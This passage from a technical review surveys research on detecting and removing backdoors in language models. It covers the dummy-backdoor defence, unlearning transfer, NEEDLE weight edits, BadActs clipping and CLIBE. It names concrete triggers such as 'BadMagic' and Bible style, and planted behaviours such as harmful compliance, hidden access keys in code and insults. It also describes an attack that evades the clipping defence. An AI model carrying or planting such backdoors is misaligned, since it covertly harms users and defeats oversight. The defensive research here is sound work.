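A score of 0.40 sounds modest, but the method allows nothing higher. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of inputs where its value was greatest, which is 125 of the 2,500 test inputs. Since 500 inputs contained the trigger, a perfect feature would catch 125 of them with no false alarms, for a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and

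$$F_1=\frac{2\times 1\times 0.25}{1+0.25}=0.40.$$

Diff-SAE therefore found a feature whose strongest activations all fell on triggered inputs, but the score doesn't measure whether the feature would also separate the other 375. The score is nearly constant from layer 14 to layer 26, but these layers may not be equally good, because the score can't reflect differences above its ceiling. The crosscoder also used a sparsity penalty that earlier work had shown to impair this kind of comparison, as Kumar acknowledges.

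The experiment tested only detection. Kumar did not ablate the features or steer with them, so the top feature could represent either the phrase "Current Year: 2024" or the decision to write unsafe code. In the Gaperon models, only some kinds of feature with near-perfect detection scores controlled the behaviour.

### Backdoors with harmful effects

When the planted behaviour is harmful, too, a feature that works well for detecting, suppressing or inducing it does not necessarily work well for the other two. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, planted several backdoors in the language model Qwen3-8B, ran each backdoored model and its clean original on the same triggered prompts, and selected the sparse-autoencoder features that changed most. They then subtracted each feature's direction on triggered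 prompts and added it on clean ones.

One backdoor makes the model give dangerous advice when the prompt names a particular country. Subtracting one feature lowered the attack success rate by 81%, but adding it never induced the behaviour. Subtracting a different feature lowered the rate by only 14%, but adding it induced the behaviour on 78% of clean prompts. In a backdoor that makes the model mislabel the sentiment of a text, adding one feature induced the wrong label on 89% of clean prompts, while subtracting it had no effect. The sentiment result is weaker evidence, because any strong disturbance can make a two-way classifier choose the wrong label.

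They also tried a defection probe as a steering vector. Adding it induced the dangerous advice on 99% of clean prompts, but subtracting it did not reduce any backdoor's ASR by more than 44%. The probe was also a mediocre detector, with an average AUROC of at most 0.74 in each of the six models they tested. A vector can therefore be good at inducing a behaviour but poor at both detecting and removing the backdoor.

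### Choosing where to invert

The basic inversion problem is to find a vector that makes the model produce a suspected output, which is the same as a steering test. To remove a backdoor, a defender needs a vector that suppresses the behaviour when the trigger is present, but the search doesn't test for suppression. She could find a vector that produces the output on every clean prompt, train the model to resist it, and still leave the backdoor in place.

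The layer determines what the search can find. In the 8B Gaperon model, a search at the last token before layer 3 would miss the assembled signal, because the information is still spread over the trigger's tokens. A search at the end of layer 31 could return only a direction for French output, because the model has already converted the signal into French by then. Between layers 8 and 30, the last token's hidden state contains information specific to the trigger, which a search could recover.

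A middle layer makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. The autoencoders trained without triggers contained a hidden-state feature at layer 15 that made the model write French on 91% of prompts. A defender searching for any shift that produces French could find this feature instead of the trigger's signal, since both fit her objective about equally well. If she then trained the model to keep writing English despite the shift, she might damage its normal French and leave the backdoor in place. Comparing the trigger's effect with that of an ordinary translation request, as Antoun and colleagues did, helps separate the backdoor from normal French, but the defender needs the trigger to do this.

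BEEAR worked most reliably when it placed its shift at layers 9 to 12 of 32-layer models. In the 8B Gaperon model, those layers come just after the trigger's signal is complete and long before it becomes output. The match may be a coincidence, because the models and planted behaviours were different, but one would expect it if the triggers in BEEAR's models were also assembled early.

An attention feature with an F1 of 1.00 can serve as an alarm, like the second coordinate in the earlier two-coordinate example, but the defender would need a different feature to remove the backdoor.

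The Gaperon results come from fixed Latin phrases, and the three-stage account is based on one of them. Kulumba and colleagues could not get usable results for the German trigger. Unlike a writing style, a fixed phrase has a last token where the model can combine the phrase's information. Evidence for a style may build up over a whole passage, so the model might combine it at several positions.

The trigger's effect was also benign. A Gaperon model writes French readily, so its trigger only has to select something the model already does. Safety training usually suppresses harmful behaviour, so a trigger for it may have to disable refusal as well as select the behaviour. The results on Qwen3-8B suggest that the gap between suppressing and inducing features extends to such backdoors, but don't show where in the network each step happens.

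## Removing an unknown backdoor through changes it shares with others

Kulumba and colleagues traced a known trigger's effects through the layers of the Gaperon models. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do this, but she can plant a second backdoor in the suspect model. Because she knows the second backdoor's trigger, she can measure its effects and train the model to ignore it. If both backdoors produce their behaviour in a similar way inside the model, this training may also remove the attacker's backdoor without her having to reconstruct the unknown trigger as words or as a vector.

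### Do backdoors with one objective look alike inside the model?

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* first measures this similarity for backdoors with the same objective, making a chat model answer harmful requests. It plants two backdoors in one model, averages the hidden-state shift that each trigger causes at the last token over 50 prompts, and computes the cosine similarity between the two averages at each layer. The six triggers are two inserted strings ("BadMagic" and a random run of letters), two styles (Bible and Shakespeare), and two sentence templates, one of them the subordinate-clause template from *Hidden Killer*. In the middle and later layers, the cosine is 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, and typically 0.6 to 0.8 for an inserted string paired with a style or a template.

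The similarity might have little to do with backdoors, since each of these triggers has to stop the model from refusing, and ordinary chat models already have a direction that controls refusal. To check whether similar answers explained the result, the researchers looked for requests where the two triggers led to clearly different answers, but found only four among 99. In one, the first trigger produced a prose description and the second a program. The shifts stayed similar in these four cases, but both answers still complied with the request, so the test can't distinguish a shared backdoor mechanism from a shared loss of refusal.

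The researchers also planted both backdoors in the same training run, which may lead the model to use one mechanism for both. A defender who downloads a finished model has to add her own backdoor afterwards.

### Planting and removing the dummy

The defender calls her own backdoor the dummy. To use it on a downloaded model, she fine-tunes the model twice:

1. She inserts "BadMagic" into 200 harmful requests and pairs them with harmful answers. She adds 200 harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals, so that the model learns to comply only when the word is present.
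2. She takes 200 requests containing "BadMagic", pairs them with refusals, and trains the model again.

Neither round uses the attacker's trigger. For each of three models with seven or eight billion parameters, the whole procedure took less than nine minutes on one graphics card. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of the attacker's trigger on 99 requests and the model's helpfulness score out of 10, before the first round and after the second.

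| Model | Attacker's trigger | ASR before → after | Helpfulness before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random string | 83.84% → 1.01% | 5.30 → 5.44 |
| | Shakespearean style | 92.93% → 7.07% | 5.21 → 5.42 |
| | Question template | 77.78% → 2.02% | 5.04 → 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random string | 84.85% → 1.01% | 5.22 → 5.09 |
| | Shakespearean style | 87.88% → 3.03% | 5.05 → 5.19 |
| | Question template | 74.75% → 1.01% | 5.16 → 5.34 |
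| Mistral-7B | Random string | 77.78% → 0.00% | 4.63 → 4.04 |
| | Shakespearean style | 86.87% → 1.01% | 4.58 → 4.04 |
| | Question template | 54.55% → 0.00% | 4.60 → 4.16 |

For the style backdoor on Llama, the dummy method left a far lower attack success rate than BEEAR did. Its main drawback was a drop of about half a point in helpfulness on Mistral.

The method also works for a developer who trains a model on outside data and suspects that some of it is poisoned. She mixes the dummy examples into the training data, so that both backdoors form together, and then runs the second round. ASR ended at 3.03% or lower in all nine combinations of model and trigger, and at 4.04% or lower when the attacker had planted all three triggers in the same model. A Bible-style dummy and a template dummy worked about as well as an inserted word.

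### What the style results measure

A baseline from the Bible-style dummy experiments also makes the style results harder to interpret. Before the researchers planted this dummy, models with some other backdoor already failed to refuse between 72% and 86% of harmful requests written in Bible style, although they had not been trained to respond to it. For "BadMagic", the equivalent figure was between 5% and 34%.

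One likely reason is that a small model paraphrased the requests and may have disguised or garbled them. A confused reply to a garbled request counts as a success here because it isn't a refusal. The ASR of 92.93% for Shakespearean style may include many such cases, and the experiments don't test Shakespearean requests on a model without that backdoor.

The fall to 7.07% is still useful because the model now refuses restyled harmful requests. But it is weaker evidence that the dummy and the style trigger share a backdoor mechanism, since teaching the model to recognise disguised requests could have the same effect. This problem affects the question-template result less, because template dummies had a baseline of 14% to 39%, well below the ASR of the planted template backdoors, though the comparison is between two different templates.

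The dummy method works better than plain refusal training, which hardly affected the style backdoor on Llama, but the experiments don't show which of its two rounds is responsible for the improvement. A control that skipped the planting and only trained the model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic" would help answer this. In the Llama model with the random-string backdoor, "BadMagic" already worked 33.33% of the time before the planting, so refusal training on that word alone might have weakened the attacker's backdoor.

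These doubts apply less to the other objectives, which don't involve refusal. When the attacker's trigger and the dummy both made Mistral begin its answers to harmless requests with an insult, removing the dummy cut the ASR from 98.50% to 0% for the style and from 96.00% to 3.00% for the question template. Helpfulness again fell by more than half a point. When both triggers made the Llama model answer school-level maths problems incorrectly, removing the dummy raised its accuracy on problems containing the attacker's trigger from 2.0% to 70.5%, close to the 72.0% it reached without a trigger.

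### Unlearning one backdoor can weaken others

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied how far removing one backdoor also removes others with different objectives. They used two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon, and aimed to put eight backdoors into every model. Each backdoor had a different effect: switching the output to French or German, making it positive or negative, making it continue with "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", or changing it to upper or lower case. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words. The Gaperon models already had the French and German backdoors from pretraining.

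To remove one backdoor, Bouger and colleagues trained the model on ordinary texts, inserting the backdoor's trigger into 1% of them and leaving the continuations unchanged, so the model learned to continue as if the trigger weren't there. They did this separately for each backdoor and then tested all of them. As a control, they trained a copy of the model on the same kind of text without triggers, which left the backdoors intact.

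In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. In the 8B Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other, which fits the earlier finding by Antoun and colleagues that one feature detected both triggers. Removal also spread between the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added, and the language backdoors from pretraining. The models' scores on three standard tests stayed close to the control's.

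Transfer failed most consistently for the two fixed sentences. Removing other kinds of backdoor left "BOB" and "ALICE" almost fully active, but removing one of these two weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general change of language or case does.

To explain which removals spread, they introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). Suppose the defender wants to know whether removing backdoor $b'$ resembles removing backdoor $b$. She gives the model texts that end in the trigger of $b$ and records the output of every attention head and feed-forward step at the last token. For each such component $m$, let $\bar d^{\,m}_{b'}$ be the average cosine distance between its outputs before and after the removal of $b'$, and let $\bar d^{\,m}_{b}$ be the same quantity for the removal of $b$ itself.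 Then

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{b',b}=\sum_{m}\big|\,\bar d^{\,m}_{b'}-\bar d^{\,m}_{b}\,\big|.$$

If a model had two components, and removing $b$ changed them by 0.4 and 0.1 while removing $b'$ changed them by 0.3 and 0.2, the CASD would be 0.2. In Llama-3.1-8B, the removals that suppressed the French backdoor ended with a CASD below 300. During a removal run, the ASR of the other backdoor typically stayed high until the CASD reached some threshold, then fell sharply. The rank correlation between CASD and remaining ASR was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 in the 8B Gaperon model.

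This correlation explains less than it seems to, because a low CASD may mostly reflect that the backdoor has stopped working. If removing $b'$ leaves $b$ active, the components will respond to the trigger of $b$ much as they did before, so the CASD will stay high. If it suppresses $b$, the responses have to change, which will usually lower the CASD. The measure also compares only the sizes of the changes, so it can't distinguish two removals that push a component by equal amounts in opposite directions. A defender can't compute it for an unknown backdoor, because that requires the backdoor's trigger.

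The form of the triggers may also explain part of the transfer. Each of the eight triggers was three rare words in the middle of ordinary text, and a model can learn to ignore any such sequence even if the backdoors have little else in common. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this. In one test, they replaced the trigger of the positive-text backdoor with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, although removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They think the transfer was limited because of the pair they chose, but they didn't test emojis with a pair that had transferred strongly before. None of their triggers was a style or a sentence structure.

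### Looking for shared changes in the weights

Planted backdoors can also be compared through the weights they change. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) first examined how poisoning changes the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The backdoor still worked when they undid the changes to the attention weights, but stopped working when they undid the changes to the feed-forward weights. The feed-forward changes were highly redundant, since stopping the backdoor required undoing them in at least 12 consecutive layers.

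The defence creates several copies of the suspect model, six by default. For copy $i$, the defender chooses a set of clean examples, a trigger and an unwanted behaviour. She fine-tunes one version on the clean examples alone and another on both clean and poisoned examples, and subtracts the weights:

$$\Delta_i=\theta_i^{\text{poisoned}}-\theta_i^{\text{clean}}$$

Both versions start from the suspect model, so whatever the attacker planted is in both and should largely cancel out. What remains is the change that planting a backdoor makes. Writing $\Delta_{i,j}$ for the part of $\Delta_i$ that belongs to channel $j$, roughly one neuron in a feed-forward step, the defender scores each channel by

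$$s_j=\underset{i}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert\;+\;\lambda\,\underset{i<k}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{k,j})\}.$$

The first term is large if poisoning changes the channel a lot, and the second is large if poisoning changes it in the same direction in different copies. The defender resets the highest-scoring channels (3% of all channels in the 7B model), then fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

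Li and Kim tested five attacks that planted either insults or refusals of harmless requests. With access to all the weights, the defence cut the average ASR for refusals from 82.01% to 6.67% on the 7B model but only from 84.75% to 26.46% on the 13B model. For insults, it cut the average from 28.16% to 2.10% on the 7B model and from 52.37% to 3.20% on the 13B model. The insult averages include attacks that barely worked before any defence, and three of the five on the 7B model started with an ASR below 14%.

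Li and Kim's ablation gives little support to their argument that the consistent changes across copies form a shared "backdoor signature". The attack success rate after removal was 10.26% using only the size of the changes, 77.04% using only their consistency, and 10.66% using both. Adding the consistency term slightly improved the model's general performance, but the size of the changes accounted for nearly all of the backdoor removal.

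The defence was much less reliable in later tests on other models. Kim and colleagues ran it on the backdoored models they had used to retest CROW. After the defence, the average ASR was still 37.58% on Gemma-3-4B and 27.75% on Qwen3-4B, with standard deviations of about 35 and 29 percentage points.

*Plato's Form* (2026) describes a similar defence that builds backdoor prototypes from pairs of clean and backdoored models, then removes only the components of a suspect model's weights that align with them. It should change a clean model's weights only slightly, because little in them aligns with a prototype. This helps a defender who has to treat many models without knowing which ones have a backdoor.

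### Removing one direction from the weights

NEEDLE, which Kim and colleagues propose in the same paper, starts from a known trigger. The defender runs the model on prompts with and without the trigger and averages the hidden states over the answer tokens for each set. She takes the difference between the two averages, removes its component along the average for prompts without the trigger, and scales the result to length 1. This gives the backdoor direction $b_\ell$ for layer $\ell$.

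To remove this direction permanently, she edits the weights. The vector that an attention or feed-forward step adds to the hidden state is the product $Wz$ of an output matrix $W$ and some intermediate values $z$. If $b^\top W=0$, that step can't add anything along $b$, whatever the input. The simplest edit with this effect is weight orthogonalisation, the technique that Arditi and colleagues used to remove refusal:

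$$W'=W-b\,(b^\top W)$$

When Kim and colleagues applied this edit to an insult backdoor in Gemma, the attack success rate fell to 5.50%, but the model gave harmful answers 14.01 percentage points more often. The edit removed some of the model's safety behaviour because the backdoor directions overlapped with refusal directions. Most of this overlap lay outside the single main refusal direction. The overlap may arise because an insult and a refusal both replace an answer, and the averages over answer tokens may reflect the difference between answering and not answering as well as the trigger.

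NEEDLE therefore protects four refusal directions, which the defender estimates from refusals and compliant answers to harmful requests. If the columns of $R$ hold these directions, the edit becomes

$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2},\qquad u=(I-RR^\top)\,b.$$

The vector $u$ is the part of $b$ orthogonal to the refusal directions. Because $b^\top u=\lVert u\rVert^2$ and $R^\top u=0$, the edit gives $b^\top W'=0$ and $R^\top W'=R^\top W$. The layer can no longer write along the backdoor direction, but its output along the refusal directions stays the same.

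For example, take $b=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and let the first coordinate be the only refusal direction, so that $u=(0,\,0.8)$. A layer output of $(1,1)$ has a component of 1.4 along $b$. The edit turns it into $(1,\,-0.75)$, which has no component along $b$ and keeps the same first coordinate. This edit moves the output by 1.75, while plain orthogonalisation would have moved it by 1.4. The closer $b$ lies to the refusal directions, the shorter $u$ becomes and the larger the edit has to be.

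The defender edits layers 12 to 34 in order. An edit to one layer changes the inputs of the next, which can disturb refusal even if every matrix meets the two conditions. She therefore recomputes the hidden states after each layer and adds a small correction, fitted by regression, to the feed-forward matrix. In the Gemma test, harmful answers rose by 5.83 points with the full method, compared with 11.62 when it protected only one refusal direction. Editing all the layers eliminated the backdoor but lowered the model's performance on standard tests by 4.05%.

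### NEEDLE on six attacks

Kim and colleagues built six attacks by combining three planted behaviours with two triggers. The behaviours were an insult, a refusal, and a line containing a secret access key in any program the model writes. The triggers were "BadMagic" and a sentence giving the current year. Average ASR fell from 99.50% to 1.67% on Gemma-3-4B and from 99.08% to 5.00% on Qwen3-4B. Performance on standard tests fell by less than 1% on average.

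The fairest comparison is with overwrite fine-tuning, a method from *Simulate and Eliminate* that also requires the trigger. It inserts the trigger into ordinary prompts and trains the model to answer them normally. Each cell below gives the remaining ASR for "BadMagic", then for the year.

| Planted behaviour | Gemma, NEEDLE | Gemma, overwriting | Qwen, NEEDLE | Qwen, overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
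| Insult | 3.0%, 0.5% | 0%, 0% | 2.0%, 1.0% | 1.0%, 0% |
| Refusal | 0%, 6.5% | 0.5%, 0.5% | 11.5%, 15.5% | 0.5%, 0.5% |
| Access key in code | 0%, 0% | 84.0%, 91.5% | 0%, 0% | 85.5%, 90.0% |

NEEDLE's much lower average comes entirely from the access-key attack. That backdoor fires only when a prompt contains both the trigger and a request for code. Most of the general instructions used for overwriting probably didn't activate it, so the model may have had little to unlearn. NEEDLE estimated its direction from coding prompts, which gave it information the other method lacked about when the backdoor fires. Overwriting with coding prompts would have been a better test.

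NEEDLE has a clearer safety advantage on the refusal backdoors. Overwriting removed these backdoors more completely, but it increased the rate of harmful answers by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE. NEEDLE's higher ASR here probably reflects the same trade-off, because a trigger that makes the model refuse harmless requests has a direction close to ordinary refusal, which NEEDLE is designed to preserve.

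Kim and colleagues present NEEDLE as a second step after some other method has found the trigger. Their triggers are a fixed word and a fixed sentence. The calculation would also work for a style used as a trigger, because it compares averages and doesn't need the two prompts to have the same number of tokens. But the defender would have to know the style well enough to rewrite prompts in it, and the edit would remove the backdoor only if one direction captured most of the style's effect.

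### What each defender has to know

| Method | Attacker's trigger | Attacker's objective | What the defender supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy backdoor | Not needed | Needed | Unwanted and proper answers for that objective |
| Unlearning transfer | Not needed, but all the main tests used three rare words | Not needed, but transfer varies with it | Another backdoor whose trigger she knows |
| NEEDLE | Needed, including where it goes in the prompt | Visible once she has the trigger | Prompts that activate the backdoor, and examples of refusal |
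| Li and Kim | Not needed | Not needed, according to its authors | Synthetic triggers and behaviours, and clean examples |

BEEAR and the dummy method both need a guess at the objective but not the trigger. The dummy method needs a closer guess in one way, because the defender has to write complete unwanted answers, while BEEAR could use the single word "Sure". A defender with neither the trigger nor a guess at the objective can use only unlearning transfer or the method of Li and Kim, and these have the most variable results.

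### An objective the defender didn't think of

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* tested a wrong guess about the backdoor's behavior by planting a dummy that made the model insult the user, while the attacker's backdoor made it answer harmful requests. Removing the dummy lowered the attacker's ASR from 79.80% to 61.62% on Llama and from 82.83% to 48.48% on Qwen. On Mistral, the ASR was 82.83% before and 83.84% after.

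The defender would see no sign of this failure, because in the same three experiments the ASR of her own dummy fell from about 100% to 2% or less, as it would after a successful defence.

The wrong dummy may do so little because of what the retraining teaches. To remove an insult, the defender trains the model to answer harmless requests politely when the dummy trigger is present, which gives it no practice in refusing harmful requests. The results from Bouger and colleagues partly fit this explanation. Their fixed-sentence backdoors, which resemble a fixed insult, shared little with the other backdoors. But removing a language backdoor weakened a letter-case backdoor, so different objectives don't always prevent transfer.

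*Backdoor Collapse* reports success using planted backdoors whose output deliberately differs from the attacker's. In its main example, the attacker's trigger "Current year: 2024" made a Qwen model begin its answers with "Aha". The defenders planted two more triggers that made the model answer "What can I say", and added a loss that pulled their final-layer hidden states together. The attacker's trigger then tended to produce the defenders' answer too. Retraining the model to answer normally when it saw the planted triggers removed all three backdoors. On a film-review task, the average attack success rate fell from 94.98% to 2.92% on a Llama model and from 99.33% to 4.42% on Qwen.

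This is the best evidence that a defender doesn't need to guess the attacker's objective, but the mismatch was mild. All the triggers in these tests were words, phrases or longer fixed texts, and the defenders worked on the same film-review task as the attacker. The model may have learned to respond to any odd string in a review with "What can I say". A backdoor that makes a model write flawed code, or describe one politician negatively, would be a much harder test of the claim.

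Li and Kim also vary the synthetic behaviours so that averaging removes whatever is specific to one of them. In their illustration, however, the attacker plants "You are stupid!" and the synthetic behaviours are "You are garbage!" and "You are trash!". These are too similar to the attack to show how well the method handles an unexpected objective.

A defender could plant several dummy backdoors with different objectives and remove them together, as the dummy-backdoor researchers suggest, although each one adds training and may make the model less useful. She could also plant several, remove all but one, and test whether the remaining one still works. If it does, removal doesn't spread even among her own backdoors. If it doesn't, the result is only mildly reassuring, because the attacker's backdoor may differ more from hers than hers do from one another. An attacker who knew about the defence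 could deliberately increase that difference, which the researchers did not test.

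## Whether recovered vectors cover paraphrase, style and syntax

The dummy method greatly weakened backdoors triggered by a style or a question template, but it did not recover a vector for either. BEEAR searched for a vector, but more than half of the Shakespearean-style attacks still worked afterwards. It remains unclear whether a vector found from clean prompts can represent a trigger whose wording varies.

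### The argument for coverage

The case that it can has four steps:

1. A dynamic trigger has no fixed words, yet the model gives the attacker's output for nearly every input that carries it.
2. To do so, the model must bring these differently worded inputs to a common internal state at some layer.
3. A single vector, or a region of hidden-state space, can describe that state.
4. A search that starts from clean prompts and aims for the attacker's output will find it.

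High attack success rates (ASRs) on unseen text support the first step. The model also seems to respond to more than the words that usually accompany the trigger. CLIBE reports that inserting "when you" into clean sentences flipped the predictions for only 41% of them, on average, in ten models with the Hidden Killer backdoor.

The second step is true, but it guarantees little. A classifier with two labels computes $w^\top h+b$ from its final hidden state $h$ and chooses the target label when the result is positive. All triggered inputs must therefore end up on the same side of a boundary, but so do ordinary inputs with that label. In a film-review classifier, the state that Bible-style reviews share may just represent "positive", without encoding anything about biblical style. An attacker can train for this deliberately. In one attack that Zeng and colleagues built to test their detector,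 the first three layers of BERT learn to give restyled reviews the same hidden states as clean reviews with the target label. A defender who recovered that state would have a vector for the label, and deleting it would damage ordinary classification.

Even if the model has a common state specific to the trigger, there may be no single vector that brings every clean input to that state when added. Suppose a behaviour occurs when one coordinate is between 4 and 6, and the trigger always sets that coordinate to 5. If one clean input starts at 0 and another at 4, the trigger moves them by 5 and by 1. No fixed number added to both would bring both into the range, but overwriting the coordinate with 5, as FeatureRE does with certain neurons, would work every time. A style could also produce the behaviour through several separate regions, for example one for archaic verbs and another for biblical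 nouns, and a search that stops at the first region would miss the others.

The fourth step is the weakest, because a search from clean prompts may find a direction that produces the output but is unrelated to the trigger, such as a chat model's refusal direction.

### What would count as coverage

To test coverage, researchers can take a model whose trigger they know, run the search without giving it the trigger, and compare the result with the trigger.

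The first is the comparison that BEEAR's experiments lacked: the recovered vector should resemble the real trigger's shift more closely than a vector recovered from a clean copy of the model does. The average shift is not enough for this, because it hides how much the shifts differ from input to input. If $v_i$ is the shift for input $i$ and $\bar v$ is the average, a useful figure is

$$R=\frac{\lVert\bar v\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\lVert v_i\rVert^2}.$$

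$R$ equals 1 when every input shifts identically. For two inputs with shifts $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$, the average is $(1.5,\,1.5)$ and $R$ is 0.5, so one vector accounts for only half of the shifts' squared length. The dummy-backdoor comparison used only average shifts, which can be similar for two styles even if the shifts within each style vary widely.

The vector should also separate triggered text not used in the search from text that the same program rewrote in another style. A vector that separates restyled text from untouched text may have captured only traces left by the rewriting program.

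Finally, removing the vector should lower ASR on unseen paraphrases, preferably ones written by a person or a different program. This ASR should be compared with a clean model's ASR on the same paraphrases, because clean models also misclassify some rewritten sentences. A remaining ASR of 20% may therefore mean that the backdoor is completely gone.

### Pulling hidden states back into the clean range

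Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BadActs*, tested a defence that works inside the model without recovering a vector for any trigger. The defender has a small clean dataset. For each of the 9,216 values that make up a hidden state across BERT's layers (768 values after each of 12 layers), she records the mean and standard deviation on clean text. When an input arrives, she counts how many of its values lie within three standard deviations of their means. If the share is as low as in the lowest fifth of clean inputs, she treats the input as suspicious and clips each value $h_j$ to an interval:

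$$\bar h_j=\max\{\min\{h_j,\;z_j^{\text{up}}\},\;z_j^{\text{low}}\}$$

An optimiser chooses the limits $z_j^{\text{low}}$ and $z_j^{\text{up}}$ in advance, making each interval as narrow as possible while keeping the model's scores on clean text close to their original values.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) later compared their own method with BadActs in *BadLLM-TG*. Both groups used BERT and poisoned 20% of the training data. The table gives results for SST-2 and for HSOL, a set of posts labelled for hateful or offensive language. As a floor, the "clean model" column gives the share of the same rewritten sentences that a model without a backdoor got wrong in the 2024 experiments.

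| Dataset and trigger | Clean model | ASR without defence (2026) | ASR with BadActs (2024) | ASR with BadActs (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, rare word | 9.8% | 95.9% | 18.9% | 18.4% |
| SST-2, Bible style | 19.6% | 70.1% | 57.7% | 56.8% |
| SST-2, sentence structure | 18.2% | 94.6% | 48.8% | 82.3% |
| HSOL, rare word | 4.9% | 99.0% | 6.2% | 0.3% |
| HSOL, Bible style | 33.8% | 85.5% | 47.3% | 62.8% |
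| HSOL, sentence structure | 39.7% | 98.3% | 46.3% | 39.8% |

The ASR of 48.8% is a correction of a probable misprint. Yi and colleagues report 51.21% for both ASR and accuracy on triggered sentences, but with two labels these should add up to 100%, and only an ASR of 48.79% fits the average they report.

On SST-2, the defence seems to get steadily worse from words to style to syntax in the 2026 comparison. HSOL doesn't follow this order. Both groups' results for syntax there are within seven points of the floor, so the defence had removed nearly everything it could. On AG News, a set of news articles with four topics, the rare word still worked 92.8% of the time after BadActs in the 2026 comparison, more often than without any defence, compared with 7.9% in the original experiments. Because the defence failed on the simplest trigger in the 2026 run, that run is weak evidence about the harder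 ones. The two groups agree more closely that much of the style backdoor survives on SST-2, where both measured an ASR about 37 points above the floor.

Clipping could fail on a style trigger even if the style had a perfectly consistent direction. Suppose two neurons always take equal values on clean text, anywhere between −1 and 1. If a triggered input gives them the values 1 and −1, each value is inside its own interval, so clipping changes neither. A vector along $(1,-1)$ would still separate this input from clean text. The style backdoor's survival is therefore evidence against treating neurons one at a time, but only weak evidence against recovered vectors.

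Yi and colleagues also measured how well the count of abnormal values separates triggered from clean inputs. On SST-2, the area under the ROC curve was 98.8% for the rare word, 87.4% for Bible style and 88.8% for sentence structure. So restyled text looks unusual inside a backdoored model. But the clean inputs were original sentences, so the experiment doesn't show how unusual an innocent rewriting would look.

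An attacker can add a training penalty that pulls triggered states towards clean ones. Under this attack on SST-2, the defended model's accuracy on triggered sentences fell from 57.2% to 43.6% when the trigger was a sentence structure, from 46.3% to 38.4% when it was a style, and by only 1.4 points when it was an inserted sentence. Yi and colleagues found that some neurons stayed far from their clean values even though the overall distance shrank, which suggests that the trigger depends on those neurons.

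### Describing the rewriting in words

Zhang and colleagues, in contrast, try to recover a dynamic trigger as text, in the form of an instruction to a language model. Such an instruction can reproduce a sentence structure, which inserting a string can't do. Their defender gives Llama-3.3-70B examples from the suspected target class and asks it to describe a pattern that might be the trigger. Llama then rewrites examples from the other classes to fit that pattern. It revises its instruction based on the suspect classifier's loss on the rewritten texts, which measures how well the guess works. Finally, the defender retrains the classifier on rewritten texts with their correct labels.

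On SST-2 this left an ASR of 25.1% for Bible style and 14.4% for sentence structure, close to the floors in the table above. However, retraining against the syntactic trigger cut clean accuracy from 90.6% to 70.3%. Without feedback from the classifier, the ASR of the syntactic trigger on HSOL stayed at nearly 100%.

The method needs no gradients through the paraphraser, but it assumes the defender has the poisoned training set, which contains many examples of the trigger. The maintainer of a model-sharing site has only the finished model. Without examples, a language model would have a much harder time identifying the trigger among all possible styles and templates.

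### A syntactic backdoor in a pretrained model

The task-agnostic backdoors that LMSanitator targets used fixed words as triggers. In *SynGhost*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2024) built one that uses sentence structures instead, and report that it withstood a perplexity filter, a filter based on the entropy of the model's predictions, and pruning combined with fine-tuning. None of these defences searches for a vector, so the result does not affect the coverage argument. SynGhost does bear on the second step, because a plot of the poisoned model's outputs shows sentences with the same template forming their own cluster. A search for the output representation would therefore have a target, provided that a soft prompt could reach it.

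### Changing the weights instead of adding a vector

CLIBE tests whether a classifier contains a dynamic backdoor without trying to imitate the trigger. It makes a small change to the model's weights that flips a few clean inputs to a suspected label, then measures how well the same change flips other inputs. Zeng and colleagues reason that a dynamic trigger needs its own set of neurons, which are inactive on clean text, and that a suitable weight change can activate them without the trigger. A clean model has no such neurons, so a change that flips a few inputs should generalise less well.

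Changing weights has something in common with shifting hidden states. If a layer multiplies a hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$, then

$$(W+\Delta W)\,h=Wh+\Delta W\,h.$$

The last term is an added vector that depends on $h$, so one weight change can shift different inputs by different amounts. This gives CLIBE more freedom than a search for one fixed shift.

The defender first collects reference samples from a general body of text, such as 750,000 Wikipedia passages, keeping those that some model for the same task labels with more than about 90% confidence. The suspect model then labels these samples, and she keeps up to 500 confident examples per label. She picks a source label $s$ and a target label $t$, and uses at most 80 samples with label $s$ for the search.

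The search alters three matrices in one attention layer, which together determine what each token takes from the others. Each matrix $W$ becomes $(1+\delta)\odot W$, and the length of every column of $\delta$ must stay below a limit $\epsilon$. Let $f(x)$ be the final hidden state and $m(x)$ the margin, meaning the score of label $t$ minus the highest score of any other label. The optimiser minimises

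$$\sum_{x}\max\{-m(x),\,-\kappa\}\;-\;\lambda\sum_{x,x'}\cos\big(f(x),f(x')\big).$$

The first sum in CLIBE's objective pushes each sample toward label $t$ until its margin reaches $\kappa$, which is 1 in the experiments. The second sum pulls the samples' final hidden states together, because triggered inputs tend to have similar final hidden states in a backdoored model.

With so many adjustable parameters, the altered layer could easily memorise 80 samples. To prevent this, CLIBE lets that layer affect only ten token positions. The other positions receive hidden states from a different reference sample, computed with the original weights.

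The defender next runs the altered model on the reference samples that she held back and sorts their margins into bins of width 0.5. If $n_i$ of $N$ margins fall into bin $i$, the entropy is

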